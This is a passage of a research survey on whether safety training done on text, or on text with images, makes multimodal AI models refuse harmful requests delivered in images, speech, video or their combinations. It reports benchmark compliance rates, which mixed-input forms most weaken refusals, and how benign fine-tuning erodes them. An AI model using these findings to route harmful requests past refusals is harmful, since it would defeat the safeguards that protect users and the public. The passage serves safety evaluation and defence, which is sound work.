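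Changing the architecture did not reliably help. With 40% of the digit and colour pairs in training, a vision transformer scored 71.0% on new pairs and an older type of network scored 66.0%. On a harder dataset of abstract shapes, the transformer scored 66.0% and the older network 80.1%, even though training covered 92% of the pairs.

Image generators show a similar pattern. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) trained generators on 10,000 to 100,000 images while withholding different numbers of combinations. Accuracy on the withheld combinations fell quickly as their number grew or the dataset shrank, especially for spatial relations. More data brought limited gains.

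Diversity can also make generalization worse if it is unevenly distributed. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on controlled mixtures of photographs, paintings, sketches and other styles. They then tested whether it could classify sketches of objects it had seen only in other styles.

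| Images in training | Accuracy on sketches of the tested objects |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Many styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Many styles, with sketches of other objects that were also possible answers | 28.1% |
| Many styles, with sketches of objects that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Many styles, with sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

Adding sketches of some possible answers made the model perform slightly worse than it did with no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned the shortcut of assuming that any sketch showed one of the objects it had already seen sketched. The improvement with sketches of unrelated objects supports this explanation. A safety dataset could create a similar shortcut if its mixed-language examples all concerned a few subjects, because a model might then associate mixing languages with those subjects.

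Even the best training mixture without sketches of the tested objects scored 7 points below the model trained on such sketches. The number of examples needed to close the gap tended to grow linearly. Very rough drawings, a separate style in the study, remained difficult no matter how many other styles the training data included.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) measured how closely large pretrained models' representations match the additive structure described earlier, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline, and those with higher scores were also more accurate on unseen combinations. This is a correlation across models, so it doesn't establish that making a given model's representations more additive would improve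 its accuracy.

### Relevance to language models

Blur and noise destroy information, and after five or six corruptions there may be little left to recognize. Translating or reformatting a request, by contrast, can preserve all of its meaning. The near-chance results on long combinations are therefore a poor guide to how language models will handle text in several languages or formats. Reversible changes, such as inverting an image's colours and rotating it, are a closer analogy. A network can fail on a new combination of these changes even when the image still contains all the information it needs.

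Errors also have different consequences for image classifiers and language models. A classifier fails whenever it can't recognize a picture, but a language model that misunderstands a harmful request usually can't fulfil it. Image accuracy doesn't separately measure the more dangerous case, in which a model understands a harmful request but fails to refuse it.

The corruption experiments are relevant mainly to form mixtures, since blurring and rotating a picture of a cat doesn't change what it shows. They are little help in predicting how a model will treat text and an image that are harmful only together. For form mixtures, they suggest caution about consistency training, which teaches a language model to respond the same way to different versions of a request. Training a model to respond the same way to pure English and pure Korean may not be enough to make it respond that way to a mixture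 of the two.

Safety training also starts from a model that has already seen a lot of mixed text, whereas Mason and colleagues' networks had never seen two corruptions together. In the closest parallel, Uselis and colleagues kept pretrained image models fixed and trained a small classifier on each model's representations. All the pretrained models did better on new combinations than a network trained from scratch, but they too improved as the classifier's training covered more combinations. On the abstract shapes, increasing the share of combinations in training from a quarter to nearly all raised accuracy from 70% to 95% for a large model called DINO and from 64% to 84% for CLIP. If refusal behaves similarly, pretraining will make safety training carry over better than training did in the small networks, and adding varied mixed examples will still help.

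## Safety training on text alone, tested on images with text

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers usually build one by attaching an image encoder to an existing language model, so a language model that refuses harmful text might also refuse when part of the request arrives as an image. Two research groups tested whether safety training on text alone is enough for this. The first concluded that it is, but the second replied that a model could pass the first group's tests without using the images.

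### Textual unlearning

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, based their approach on the way these models process images. An encoder V turns the image x into a list of numbers, and a projection layer P converts that list into the kind of representation the language model L uses for words. The reply is

y = L(e, P(V(x)))

where e represents the text of the request. Because every input ends up in the language model, training that component might protect against harmful images as well as harmful text. Text is also much easier to collect than harmful image-text pairs, and the advantage grows as developers add audio or video. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and the projection layer and trained only the language model, on text, with a method they call textual unlearning.

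Unlearning makes harmful replies less probable as well as making refusals more probable. The loss has three parts:

loss = −0.5 × l_harm + l_match + l_utility

The first two parts both measure how improbable a given reply is under the model, using −Σ log p(yᵢ | request, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁), where yᵢ is the i-th piece of the reply. For l_harm, the reply is a harmful answer to a harmful request. Because l_harm has a minus sign in front of it, training lowers this answer's probability. For l_match, the reply is a refusal of the same request, and training raises its probability. The third part, l_utility, compares the trained model with the original on harmless requests. It is zero when both models give every possible reply the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities diverge.

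For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on images with text. They used a narrow dataset, FigStep, which contains only pictures of typed instructions, and a broad one, JailbreakV, which draws on eight sources. The table shows harmful compliance rates for the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, scored by Llama Guard, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe. Jailbreak in Pieces is a test built around harmful images.

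| Safety training | Text requests | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailbreakV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 16.2% | 75.7% | 37.5% |
| Unlearning, text only | 6.0% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Fine-tuning, narrow image-text set | 15.1% | 61.1% | 38.2% |
| Unlearning, narrow image-text set | 11.1% | 28.5% | 21.0% |
| Fine-tuning, broad image-text set | 9.8% | 7.9% | 6.8% |

Text-only unlearning gave the lowest rate in every column. Fine-tuning on the narrow image-text set barely helped, but fine-tuning on the broad set worked almost as well as text-only unlearning. A second model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, showed the same pattern. Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that the range of harms in the training data matters much more than whether the data include images. Training on text took about 2 hours, compared with about 14 for image-text data.

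The two fine-tuning runs support the claim about range, since they used the same method and both included images. The claim about images has weaker support, because no two runs differed only in whether the training data included images. Text-only unlearning differed from fine-tuning on the broad set in both method and data, and the method clearly mattered. Compliance on Jailbreak in Pieces was less than half as high after unlearning on the narrow set as after fine-tuning on it. The broad set also came from the same collection as the JailbreakV test, although the researchers kept the test examples out of it.

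Three volunteers judged replies without knowing which training method had produced them, and their ratings broadly agreed with the automatic scores. On Jailbreak in Pieces, they put harmful compliance at 92.0% before the added training, 7.7% after text-only unlearning and 19.2% after fine-tuning on the broad set.

### Whether the tests required the image

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, argued that such results were possible because the text in these tests usually revealed the harm. They call this visual safety information leakage. Let J be a judge that labels an input safe or unsafe, T the text and I the image. A harmful pair leaks if

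J(T, I) = J(T) = unsafe

If the text in an image-text pair reveals the harm by itself, a model can correctly refuse the pair even if it ignores the image. To measure this leakage, Hu and colleagues calculated the share of pairs that a judge considered harmful, then the share in which the judge also considered the text alone harmful. Subtracting the second share from the first gives the proportion of pairs in which the image was needed to recognize the harm.

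| Dataset | Pair harmful | Pair and text alone harmful | Difference | Difference with GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 54.80% | 54.40% | 0.40 | 4.95 |
| JailbreakV | 65.36% | 65.00% | 0.36 | 3.57 |
| HarmBench (image part) | 30.91% | 30.00% | 0.91 | 4.36 |
| VLSafe | 91.35% | 91.08% | 0.27 | 0.00 |

The main judge was a version of Llama Guard that accepts images, and every difference it measured was below one point. But this judge may have made little use of the images. When Hu and colleagues later tested it on 100 unsafe replies to pairs without leakage, it classified only 5% of them as unsafe. A judge that ignored images entirely would find no difference on any dataset, so the GPT-4o figures are probably more reliable. Even by those figures, the text alone revealed the harm in 92% to 100% of the harmful pairs.

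The audit covered JailbreakV but not Jailbreak in Pieces, the test on which text-only unlearning had produced its largest improvement. Leakage may explain that improvement too. In one example that Chakraborty and colleagues print, the text already describes a crime and the image only supplies the objects involved, but nobody has measured how common such examples are in the test.

Hu and colleagues then built VLSBench, which contains 2,241 image-text pairs in which the text is harmless by itself and the image supplies the dangerous context. They trained several models on text or on images with text and tested them on both the leaking datasets and VLSBench. The next table gives harmful compliance rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which are 100% minus the published safety rates. On VLSBench, a reply counts as safe if it refuses or gives a suitable warning.

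| Safety training | JailbreakV | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 48.9% | 49.4% | 74.7% | 93.4% |
| Fine-tuning, text | 4.3% | 3.6% | 0.4% | 86.0% |
| Fine-tuning, images with text | 18.1% | 0.8% | 4.1% | 78.7% |
| Preference optimization, text | 9.9% | 9.4% | 2.0% | 86.0% |
| Preference optimization, images with text | 2.9% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 73.0% |

On the three leaking datasets, both kinds of training removed most of the harmful compliance, and neither was consistently better. On VLSBench, both left the model complying with most requests, but text-only training did clearly worse. The two preference-optimization runs are the easiest to compare, because the text-only run used the same examples with the images removed. Including the images lowered compliance by another 13 points. The fine-tuning runs used different datasets for text and for images with text,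 so differences in the subjects covered could explain some of the gap between those runs.

Text-only training still helped on VLSBench, though how much depended on the model. For the two sizes of LLaVA, it achieved 31% to 50% of the reduction in compliance that image-text training did. For Qwen2-VL-7B, a stronger model, text-only training cut compliance from 86.2% to 32.6%, and image-text training cut it to 21.6%, so text-only training achieved 83% of the reduction. VLSBench therefore doesn't show that text-only training always fails when the image matters.

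VLSBench has no harmless pairs, so a model could also score better by becoming more cautious about every image. The image-text fine-tuning data may even have encouraged this. It came from VLGuard, a collection that Zhang, Qiu and colleagues later audited in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026). A simple classifier using only colour statistics separated VLGuard's harmful examples from its harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.989. (AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) A model fine-tuned on VLGuard could therefore have learned to treat certain kinds of picture as harmful.

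### Loss of general ability

The two groups also disagreed about whether textual unlearning damages a model. Chakraborty and colleagues reported that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 68.2% of ordinary questions about images correctly before unlearning and 68.5% after. When Hu and colleagues applied the same loss with the same weights to that model, it began to repeat itself and lost much of its general ability. Its score on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended questions about images, fell from 29.8 to 0, and its scores on both halves of another test, MME, also fell to 0. Its accuracy on a third test, MMMU, dropped from 36.4% to 24.2%.

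The training procedures differed in ways that could explain the conflict. Chakraborty and colleagues trained small add-on components and left the model's original parameters unchanged, while Hu and colleagues adjusted all of the model's parameters. The two groups also used different harmless text to keep the model close to its original behaviour. Chakraborty and colleagues also reported a worrying drop on harmless text questions, where a model that predicts human preferences scored the unlearned version at 0.31, down from 0.49.

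The loss itself makes such damage possible. As the probability of a harmful reply approaches zero, −0.5 × l_harm keeps falling without limit, so training can go on lowering the total loss by making that reply ever less probable, even at the cost of coherent writing. Hu and colleagues also tested a gentler method, in which the penalty on a harmful reply is

log(1 + r^β)

where r is the reply's current probability divided by its original probability and β is a positive constant. This penalty flattens out near zero as r falls, so training has little reason to push further. With it, the model kept most of its ability, scoring 26.7 on MM-Vet and 35.1% on MMMU. Plain fine-tuning on text scored 30.6 and 33.9%. The collapse was thus a problem with one form of unlearning under one procedure, and text-only safety training in general doesn't cause it.

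### Harmful writing inside an image

MM-SafetyBench is a fairer test of form mixtures because it presents the same harmful questions as plain text and with the harmful phrase written in an image. Hu and colleagues ran it on three models before and after safety fine-tuning. They stressed that image-text training protected better than text training, but their results also show how much of the composition gap text training removed. The table gives this gap relative to plain text, in percentage points.

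| Model | Safety fine-tuning | Plain text | Writing in an image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None added | 53.8% | 80.3% | 27 |
| | Text | 32.6% | 37.6% | 5 |
| | Images with text | 25.1% | 4.8% | −20 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None added | 47.0% | 79.6% | 33 |
| | Text | 28.3% | 44.8% | 16 |
| | Images with text | 24.3% | 5.2% | −19 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None added | 38.2% | 72.2% | 34 |
| | Text | 28.9% | 25.6% | −3 |
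| | Images with text | 3.0% | 4.1% | 1 |

Safety training on text eliminated the gap in Qwen2-VL-7B, cut it by about four fifths in the smaller LLaVA model and halved it in the larger one. It was less effective for the LLaVA models when an illustration accompanied the text, leaving gaps of 15 and 20 points. Chakraborty and colleagues found a similar result on FigStep, whose images consist of typed instructions. LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of harmful compliance on FigStep, as judged by human raters, fell from 53.8% to 5.7% after text-only unlearning.

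These results are good evidence that refusals learned from text can carry over to mixtures of forms. The models could already read writing in images, so text training mostly had to teach them how to respond to the content. The trained models still failed often, giving harmful answers about 30% of the time even to plain-text questions. Image-text training lowered the rate of harmful answers much further for writing in images, but part of that advantage may come from familiarity with the test's phrasing. Hu and colleagues note that most of the test questions share a phrasing that directs the model to the image, which the text-only training data lack.

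### Harmless parts that are harmful together

Text-only training helps less with joint-meaning mixtures, where practice at refusing openly harmful text is of little use. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a person asks how to serve the dish in a photograph. The request is harmless if the food is fresh but dangerous if it is spoiled.

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, the first benchmark devoted to such mixtures. It has 167 image-text pairs written by people and 102 made with help from GPT-4o. Only about one in twenty of the 2,000 images initially collected for the GPT-4o-assisted pairs led to a usable one. GPT-4V did best of the 15 models tested, all from 2023 and 2024, giving safe responses to 53.3% of the human-written pairs. Thirteen of the models scored below 50%. Closed models did better than open ones, which the paper attributes to safety training on images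 and text together. Developers of open models had often trained only the language component for safety. The comparison is suggestive, but the closed and open models differed in many other ways.

HoliSafe, a larger benchmark with 4,031 test pairs, makes it possible to compare joint-meaning mixtures with other kinds of image-text input. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HoliSafe*, sorted pairs by whether the image, the text, both or neither would be unsafe alone. The last group includes pairs that are harmful together and pairs that are harmless. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, two open models had these harmful compliance rates:

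| Source of the harm | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 75.9% | 56.1% |
| Image only | 70.9% | 62.0% |
| Both | 78.6% | 48.4% |
| Only the combination | 91.2% | 86.8% |

Both models did worst when the harm lay only in the combination of image and text, and they refused fewer than 2% of the harmless pairs. The requests differ between rows, so these differences are not composition gaps. Some of the joint-meaning cases may also be milder or more debatable. The percentages depend heavily on the judge as well: InternVL2.5-8B averaged 63.3% over the four rows with Claude as judge and 80.1% with Gemini 2.0.

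Newer models show the same weakness when they only have to label inputs. For *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) had 17 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, classify 8,187 image-text pairs as safe, borderline or unsafe. Accuracy was about 90% when the image, the text and the combination were all unsafe, but between about 20% and 55% when only the combination was unsafe. In 34% of the cases where the models misclassified the pair, they had classified both the image and the text correctly, so the error lay in combining them. In the rest, they had misclassified at least one part. Asking the models to assess the image, the text and the combination in turn helped weaker models, such as GPT-4o, but made almost no difference to stronger ones.

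The leading models of late 2026 do better, at least on everyday hazards. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, tested seven commercial models on MSSBench, which pairs each of 600 requests with one safe scene and one unsafe scene. The table shows results for four of these models and for a rule that labels any image longer than 640 pixels unsafe. The last column covers 88 requests whose two images are similar in size.

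| Model or rule | Correct on safe scenes | Correct on unsafe scenes | Accuracy with matched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.3% | 82.5% | 92.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 84.3% | 79.3% | 81.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 84.8% | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 81.8% | 49.7% | 66.5% |
| Image-size rule | 93.0% | 71.7% | 50.0% |

All seven models were more accurate on safe scenes than on unsafe ones, so they tended to miss real dangers rather than report false ones. Overall, the image-size rule matched or beat every model except Claude Opus 5.5, because the safe and unsafe photographs came from different sources. The rule dropped to chance on the matched images, but the models didn't, so they must have been using more than image size.

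Other benchmarks also have shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues audited five, including MSSBench, and found that images alone predicted the labels in all of them. When Barrios and Barrios showed 14 small open models only the text of HoliSafe's requests, the best model separated harmful image-text pairs from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.914, and seven of the 14 did better without the image than with it. ETRI, the Korean research institute where HoliSafe was developed, reports safe-response rates of 93% and 97% for two models safety-trained on HoliSafe's own training data. Those scores may partly reflect cues in the wording that the training and test questions share.

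Zhang and colleagues built a stricter test by pairing both safe and hazardous scenes with two kinds of request, one to describe the scene and one to act on it. Only the request to act in a hazardous scene is unsafe. A rule that uses only the image or only the text can pick out the unsafe pair in at most half of the groups. A rule that adds a text score to an image score can still pass, as in the earlier example with one harmful pair out of four. The test therefore shows whether information from both the image and the text is present, but not whether the model can handle cases where the harm depends on how the two match.

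SIUO remains hard for recent open models. Barrios and Barrios combined it with MOSSBench, a benchmark in which the harmful intent is usually clear from the text. Of the 14 small models they tested, 13 rated SIUO's harmful pairs as safer than MOSSBench's. One would expect this pattern from models that learned about harm mainly from text, although the two benchmarks also differ in their subjects and images.

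Even a model that detects a danger may not act on it. Barrios and Barrios tested two small models, with 2 and 3 billion parameters. When asked directly, both rated the unsafe scene as riskier than the safe one at least 92% of the time. But when the models answered 150 MSSBench requests without any instruction to consider safety, the first warned of some risk in 55% of unsafe scenes and 45% of safe ones, and the second did so in about a quarter of each.

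Some failures on joint-meaning mixtures may have little to do with images. Hu and colleagues took 200 pairs from VLSBench and replaced each image with a written description. Harmful compliance fell from 84.0% to 77.5% for Qwen2-VL-7B but rose from 83.0% to 88.5% for InternVL2.5-8B. With so few pairs, either change could be due to chance. Both models failed most of the time with either version, which suggests that they mainly struggled to infer the danger from harmless-looking details. Training on text-only examples that require this kind of inference might therefore improve safety on images too, but neither Hu's group nor Chakraborty's trained a model on any.

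## Safety training on one or two modalities, tested on three

Some models accept text, images, video and sound in a single input. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven such models and then gave one further safety training. The only datasets available for this training contained either text alone or text with images, so none of the examples combined a typed instruction with both a picture and a spoken phrase.

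### One request in 24 forms

The benchmark starts from 972 harmful requests in eight categories, such as fraud, hate speech and physical harm. Pan and colleagues rendered each request in 24 forms, which gives 23,328 test inputs:

- Four forms use one modality: typed text, an image of writing, a video of writing, or speech.
- Eight forms combine typed text with an image, a video or speech.
- Twelve forms combine typed text, speech and either an image or a video.

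In the mixed forms, the typed instruction refers to the other media, which convey the harmful phrase. The pictures may show a generated scene, writing or both, and the speech may be clear or noisy.

All 24 forms are meant to express the same request, so the mixed ones are form mixtures. In those with three modalities, the speech repeats what the image or video already conveys, so a model only has to recognize the harm in one of them and doesn't have to combine clues from both.

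Generated scenes were the hardest to match to the original requests. Two AI models checked every image and video, and in the first round both accepted only 80.6% of the images and 73.5% of the videos. After a second attempt at the failures, people settled the remaining 96 of the 1,944 items. About a quarter of the failures were ambiguous pictures of abstract ideas. All the images, videos and speech are synthetic, so the results may not hold for real photographs or for people speaking in noisy rooms.

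The requests came from five public test sets, and 439 of them came from a text-only set. If developers trained their models on these or similar requests, the models would look safer on the typed versions than on the others.

### Scoring only what a model understood

Pan and colleagues asked each model a separate, harmless question about what it could see, hear or read, to avoid counting misunderstandings as safe replies. Five language models compared the answer with the original text of the request and decided by majority vote whether the tested model had understood the input. The same five judged whether the tested model's reply to the actual request was harmful and whether it was a refusal. People reviewed the cases where the judges split three to two.

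Two rates then cover only the n inputs that the model understood. If h of the replies were harmful and f were refusals,

conditional compliance rate: c = h/n

conditional refusal rate: r = f/n

The two rates don't have to add up to 1, because a model can also give a harmless reply without refusing. A safety score combines them:

safety score = (1 − c)(1 + 0.5r) / 1.5

A model that always refuses scores 1, while one that never refuses but also never produces harmful output scores 0.67. The benchmark has no harmless requests, so it can't detect over-refusal.

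The consistency score is

consistency = exp(−5σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of a model's safety scores across the 24 forms. If σ is 0.1, consistency is 0.61. The score measures only evenness, so a model that is equally unsafe in every form gets a high one.

Counting only the inputs a model understood weakens the comparison between forms. A model may understand 900 of the requests as text and 600 as video, and those 600 may be unusually easy or hard to refuse. A correct description is also imperfect evidence of understanding, since a model might describe a picture well when asked but fail to take it into account while following an instruction.

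### Results for eleven models

The table gives the conditional compliance rate, averaged over the forms with one, two and three modalities. The Gemini models are the only closed models included, because only their API accepted text, audio and images together.

| Model | One modality | Two | Three | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9% | 20.5% | 28.8% | 0.57 |
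| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9% | 25.6% | 36.8% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 18.4% | 28.8% | 33.5% | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 26.9% | 33.5% | 37.9% | 0.77 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% | 0.45 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.7% | 36.5% | 46.3% | 0.58 |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% | 0.42 |
| Unified-IO2 | 60.3% | 57.8% | 64.9% | 0.83 |

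Every model complied more often when given inputs in three modalities than in one. In every model except Unified-IO2, adding a second modality raised compliance more than adding a third. Unified-IO2 has the highest consistency score because it does badly throughout.

Low compliance on single modalities was a poor predictor of low compliance on mixed inputs. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest rate on single modalities but reached 28.8% on three, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher rate on single modalities and the lowest on three. A hidden difference in refusal margins on single modalities can't explain this. Converting the average rates into margins, as in the earlier calculations, gives Gemini 3 Flash the larger margin on one modality. Mixing weakened its refusal much more, reducing its margin by 2.3 units between one modality and three, compared with 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro also did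 worse on mixed inputs than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Pan and colleagues report that only Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Omni exceeded 0.6 on both average safety and consistency. Gemini 3 Pro's published safety scores for one, two and three modalities are 0.89, 0.78 and 0.75, but applying the safety formula to its average compliance and refusal rates gives about 0.86, 0.69 and 0.64. Because of this discrepancy, the compliance rates are a more reliable basis for comparison.

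### The composition gap with three modalities

The averages above don't show the composition gap, because calculating it requires the worst pure component. A 2025 version of the study gives separate rates for text, images and speech. It covered ten models, used a single judge and inferred from the reply whether the model had understood, so its figures differ somewhat from the later ones. The next table shows compliance rates for eight of the models, with the gap in percentage points in the last column.

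| Model | Text | Image | Speech | All three | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2% | 6.2% | 2.8% | 10.6% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 28.0% | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 17.3% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 26.5% | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 36.2% | 31.0% | 24.9% | 40.6% | 4 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 9.7% | 22.3% | 13.0% | 43.5% | 21 |
| VITA-1.5 | 8.3% | 3.1% | 3.8% | 42.7% | 34 |
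| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 15.6% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 62.4% | 45 |
| Unified-IO2 | 62.4% | 60.4% | 66.4% | 66.3% | 0 |

Half of the models had gaps of 21 to 45 points, which are too large for one weak modality to explain. MiniCPM-o-2.6 had nearly the same compliance rate on text, images and speech, but that rate roughly quadrupled when the three were combined. A model with a small gap can still have poor safety. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, for example, fulfilled over a third of the requests in plain text.

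The least safe single input type also varies between models, so testers can't assume it is always speech or always text. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), which also scored only the inputs models understood, found that Phi-4 gave more toxic replies to spoken prompts and Qwen2 gave more to written ones, though the differences were fairly small.

The 2025 version also isolates the effect of adding speech. Adding clear speech to a typed instruction and a generated scene raised compliance in all ten models, by 9 points on average. When the picture also contained the harmful phrase in writing, adding speech left average compliance unchanged, raising it in six models and lowering it in four. Speech may have raised compliance mainly by making a vague picture explicit. If so, part of the apparent effect of a third modality comes from clearer requests,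 and adding one to an already clear request may raise compliance little further.

The weakest input form varied by model. For six of the ten it involved three modalities, but for MiniCPM-o-2.6 it was typed text with a picture that contained both a scene and writing. The model complied with 78.6% of the requests it understood in that form and refused 3.1%. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) found that the most vulnerable combination of inputs also varied among models that generate video with sound. A developer who tests only the combination that worked best against another model could therefore miss the worst one for their own.

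### How much safety training carries over

Pan and colleagues tested transfer directly by training MiniCPM-o-2.6 on two text-only safety datasets and two that pair images with text. The table covers one of each, HH-Harmless (text-only) and VLGuard (image-text). It shows how much of the possible improvement in safety score each dataset achieved on different kinds of input.

| Training data | Test input | Type included in the data | Improvement recovered |
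|---|---|---|---|
| HH-Harmless | Text | Yes | 48% |
| HH-Harmless | Image, audio and text | No | 26% |
| VLGuard | Image and text | Yes | 69% |
| VLGuard | Audio and text | No | 57% |
| VLGuard | Image, audio and text | No | 51% |

Transfer was partial with both datasets. With text-only training, the share recovered on three modalities was a little over half the share recovered on text. VLGuard contains no sound, but the share recovered by training on it was more than four fifths as large on audio with text as on images with text, and about three quarters as large on all three modalities combined.

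In absolute terms, text-only training improved the model's safety score more on image, audio and text together (by roughly 0.18, from about 0.3) than on text alone (by roughly 0.12, from about 0.75). But the combination had much more room to improve, assuming a maximum score of 1, and its score after training was still only about 0.5. VLGuard raised it to about 0.65, which is still lower than the model's score on plain text before safety training.

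Comparing results between the two datasets is less informative than comparing different inputs within one run, where the training is identical. The VLGuard run used supervised fine-tuning and the HH-Harmless run used preference optimization, so VLGuard's advantage could come from the method, the subjects covered or the images.

The colour shortcut in VLGuard's pictures, described earlier, can't explain all of this transfer. A model that had only learned to refuse certain pictures would not improve on audio with text, which includes no pictures, so the 57% recovery there must have another source. The model may have learned something general about harm, or it may have become more likely to refuse any request, and the benchmark results don't show which.

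Three methods that protect a model at run time, without changing its parameters, generally worked less well than training on images with text. To cover the missing combinations, Pan and colleagues then converted existing training data into the matching modalities, but this helped only slightly. They concluded that the same amount of matching data helps less with more complex combinations because these require harder reasoning about safety.

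That explanation fits mixtures whose meaning comes from combining the inputs better than it fits this benchmark, where the image and the speech convey the same phrase. The converted data may also have lacked variety, because conversion changes the form of the examples without adding new subjects. The experiment used a fixed amount of data and one small model that was unusually weak on mixed inputs, so it doesn't show that matching data would fail in larger quantities or in a stronger model.

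An experiment in the 2025 version suggests even weaker transfer. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on the text of all 972 test requests to see what would happen if the test leaked into training data. Safety improved on every type of input, most of all on text. But on three modalities the safety score rose by only about 0.02, even though the models had trained on the same requests. The training was light, with two passes through preference pairs the models had generated, so the result probably understates what text training can do.

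### Recognizing harm in an unfamiliar modality

Safety classifiers only label inputs, so they test whether a model can recognize harm, not whether it refuses. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, trained a classifier on three of the four modalities (text, images, video and audio) and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each in turn. They measured F1, which is high only when a classifier catches most harmful inputs and raises few false alarms. Averaged over all four modalities, F1 was 77.5 when the training data included the modality and 75.8 when they didn't. (The paper's own averages, 81.8 and 79.4, omit audio.)

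Safety knowledge therefore carried over almost completely between single-modality inputs. The underlying model, Qwen2.5-Omni, could already process all four modalities, so the classifier only had to apply the safety judgements it had already learned. Some of the audio tests were also spoken versions of written tests, and leaving text out of training lowered the scores on those.

Mixed inputs were harder. The full training set contained all four modalities separately and images paired with text, but Zhu and colleagues list no videos or recordings paired with text. On both of those pairings, the classifier became less accurate than the original model when trained only on labels, but more accurate when the training examples also included written explanations of each judgement. Writing out intermediate steps similarly helped the small transformers described earlier. Zhu and colleagues scored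 the mixed tests only by accuracy, which they used for benchmarks made up entirely of unsafe examples, so a tendency to call everything unsafe would have raised the scores.

*Omni-UBench* (2026) reports that later classifiers fine-tuned for safety detect 93–99% of the harmful inputs in Omni-SafetyBench. A model that complies with these inputs has therefore usually missed or ignored harm that another model of the same general kind can detect. However, classifiers might also reach these rates by reacting to the standard phrasing of the typed instructions, so *Omni-UBench* includes harmless questions with similar phrasing to measure how often classifiers reject them.

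Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even though it still detects the harm internally. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found this in audio models fine-tuned on harmless data. In Audio Flamingo 3, the same material weakened refusals when it was audio but not when it was text. In Qwen2.5-Omni, both versions weakened refusals, and text weakened them more. Adding ordinary audio training to a safe text model may therefore weaken its refusals even if none of the training data is harmful.

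Researchers can also use text to produce safety training examples in a new modality, instead of relying on text training alone to transfer. In *SafeVid*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that safety training on static content fails to transfer to video. They gave a language model detailed written descriptions of videos so that it could reason about safety in words, and built 350,000 preference pairs for training video models.

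### Harm that depends on all three parts

*MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tests joint-meaning mixtures with 1,196 scenarios, each consisting of an image, a sound clip and a written utterance. A scenario is unsafe only if several conditions hold at once, so no single part should be enough to classify it. Each unsafe scenario is paired with a safe one that differs in only one or two conditions. Models have to label each scenario as safe or unsafe, which tests judgement rather than refusal.

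The best models in the main comparison, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 64.5% and 64.4%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Results depended strongly on the kind of harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 80.6% of unsafe scenarios involving physical harm but only 44.0% of those involving social harm, such as exclusion or exploitation. Other models tended to label scenarios unsafe whether or not they were. OmniVinci, for example, correctly labeled 92.6% of the unsafe scenarios about property damage but only 16.6% of the safe ones.

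Part of the difficulty was perception. When Luong and colleagues replaced the images with written descriptions, accuracy rose markedly in the models they tested. Replacing the sound with descriptions helped Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B slightly but made two smaller models worse. They also measured the share of the conditions determining the label that appeared in a model's written reasoning. The highest share, for Gemini 2.5 Flash on property damage, was below half. The models tended to describe the setting, such as an office or a slamming door, and overlook what made it unsafe, such as an interview that ended abruptly. The exact shares are uncertain because GPT-4o judged the matches and agreed only moderately with human annotators.

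Better perception alone would probably not solve the problem. In a further test, Luong and colleagues described the true conditions in words to three models, so the models only had to draw the conclusion. The averages in the table weight safe and unsafe scenarios equally.

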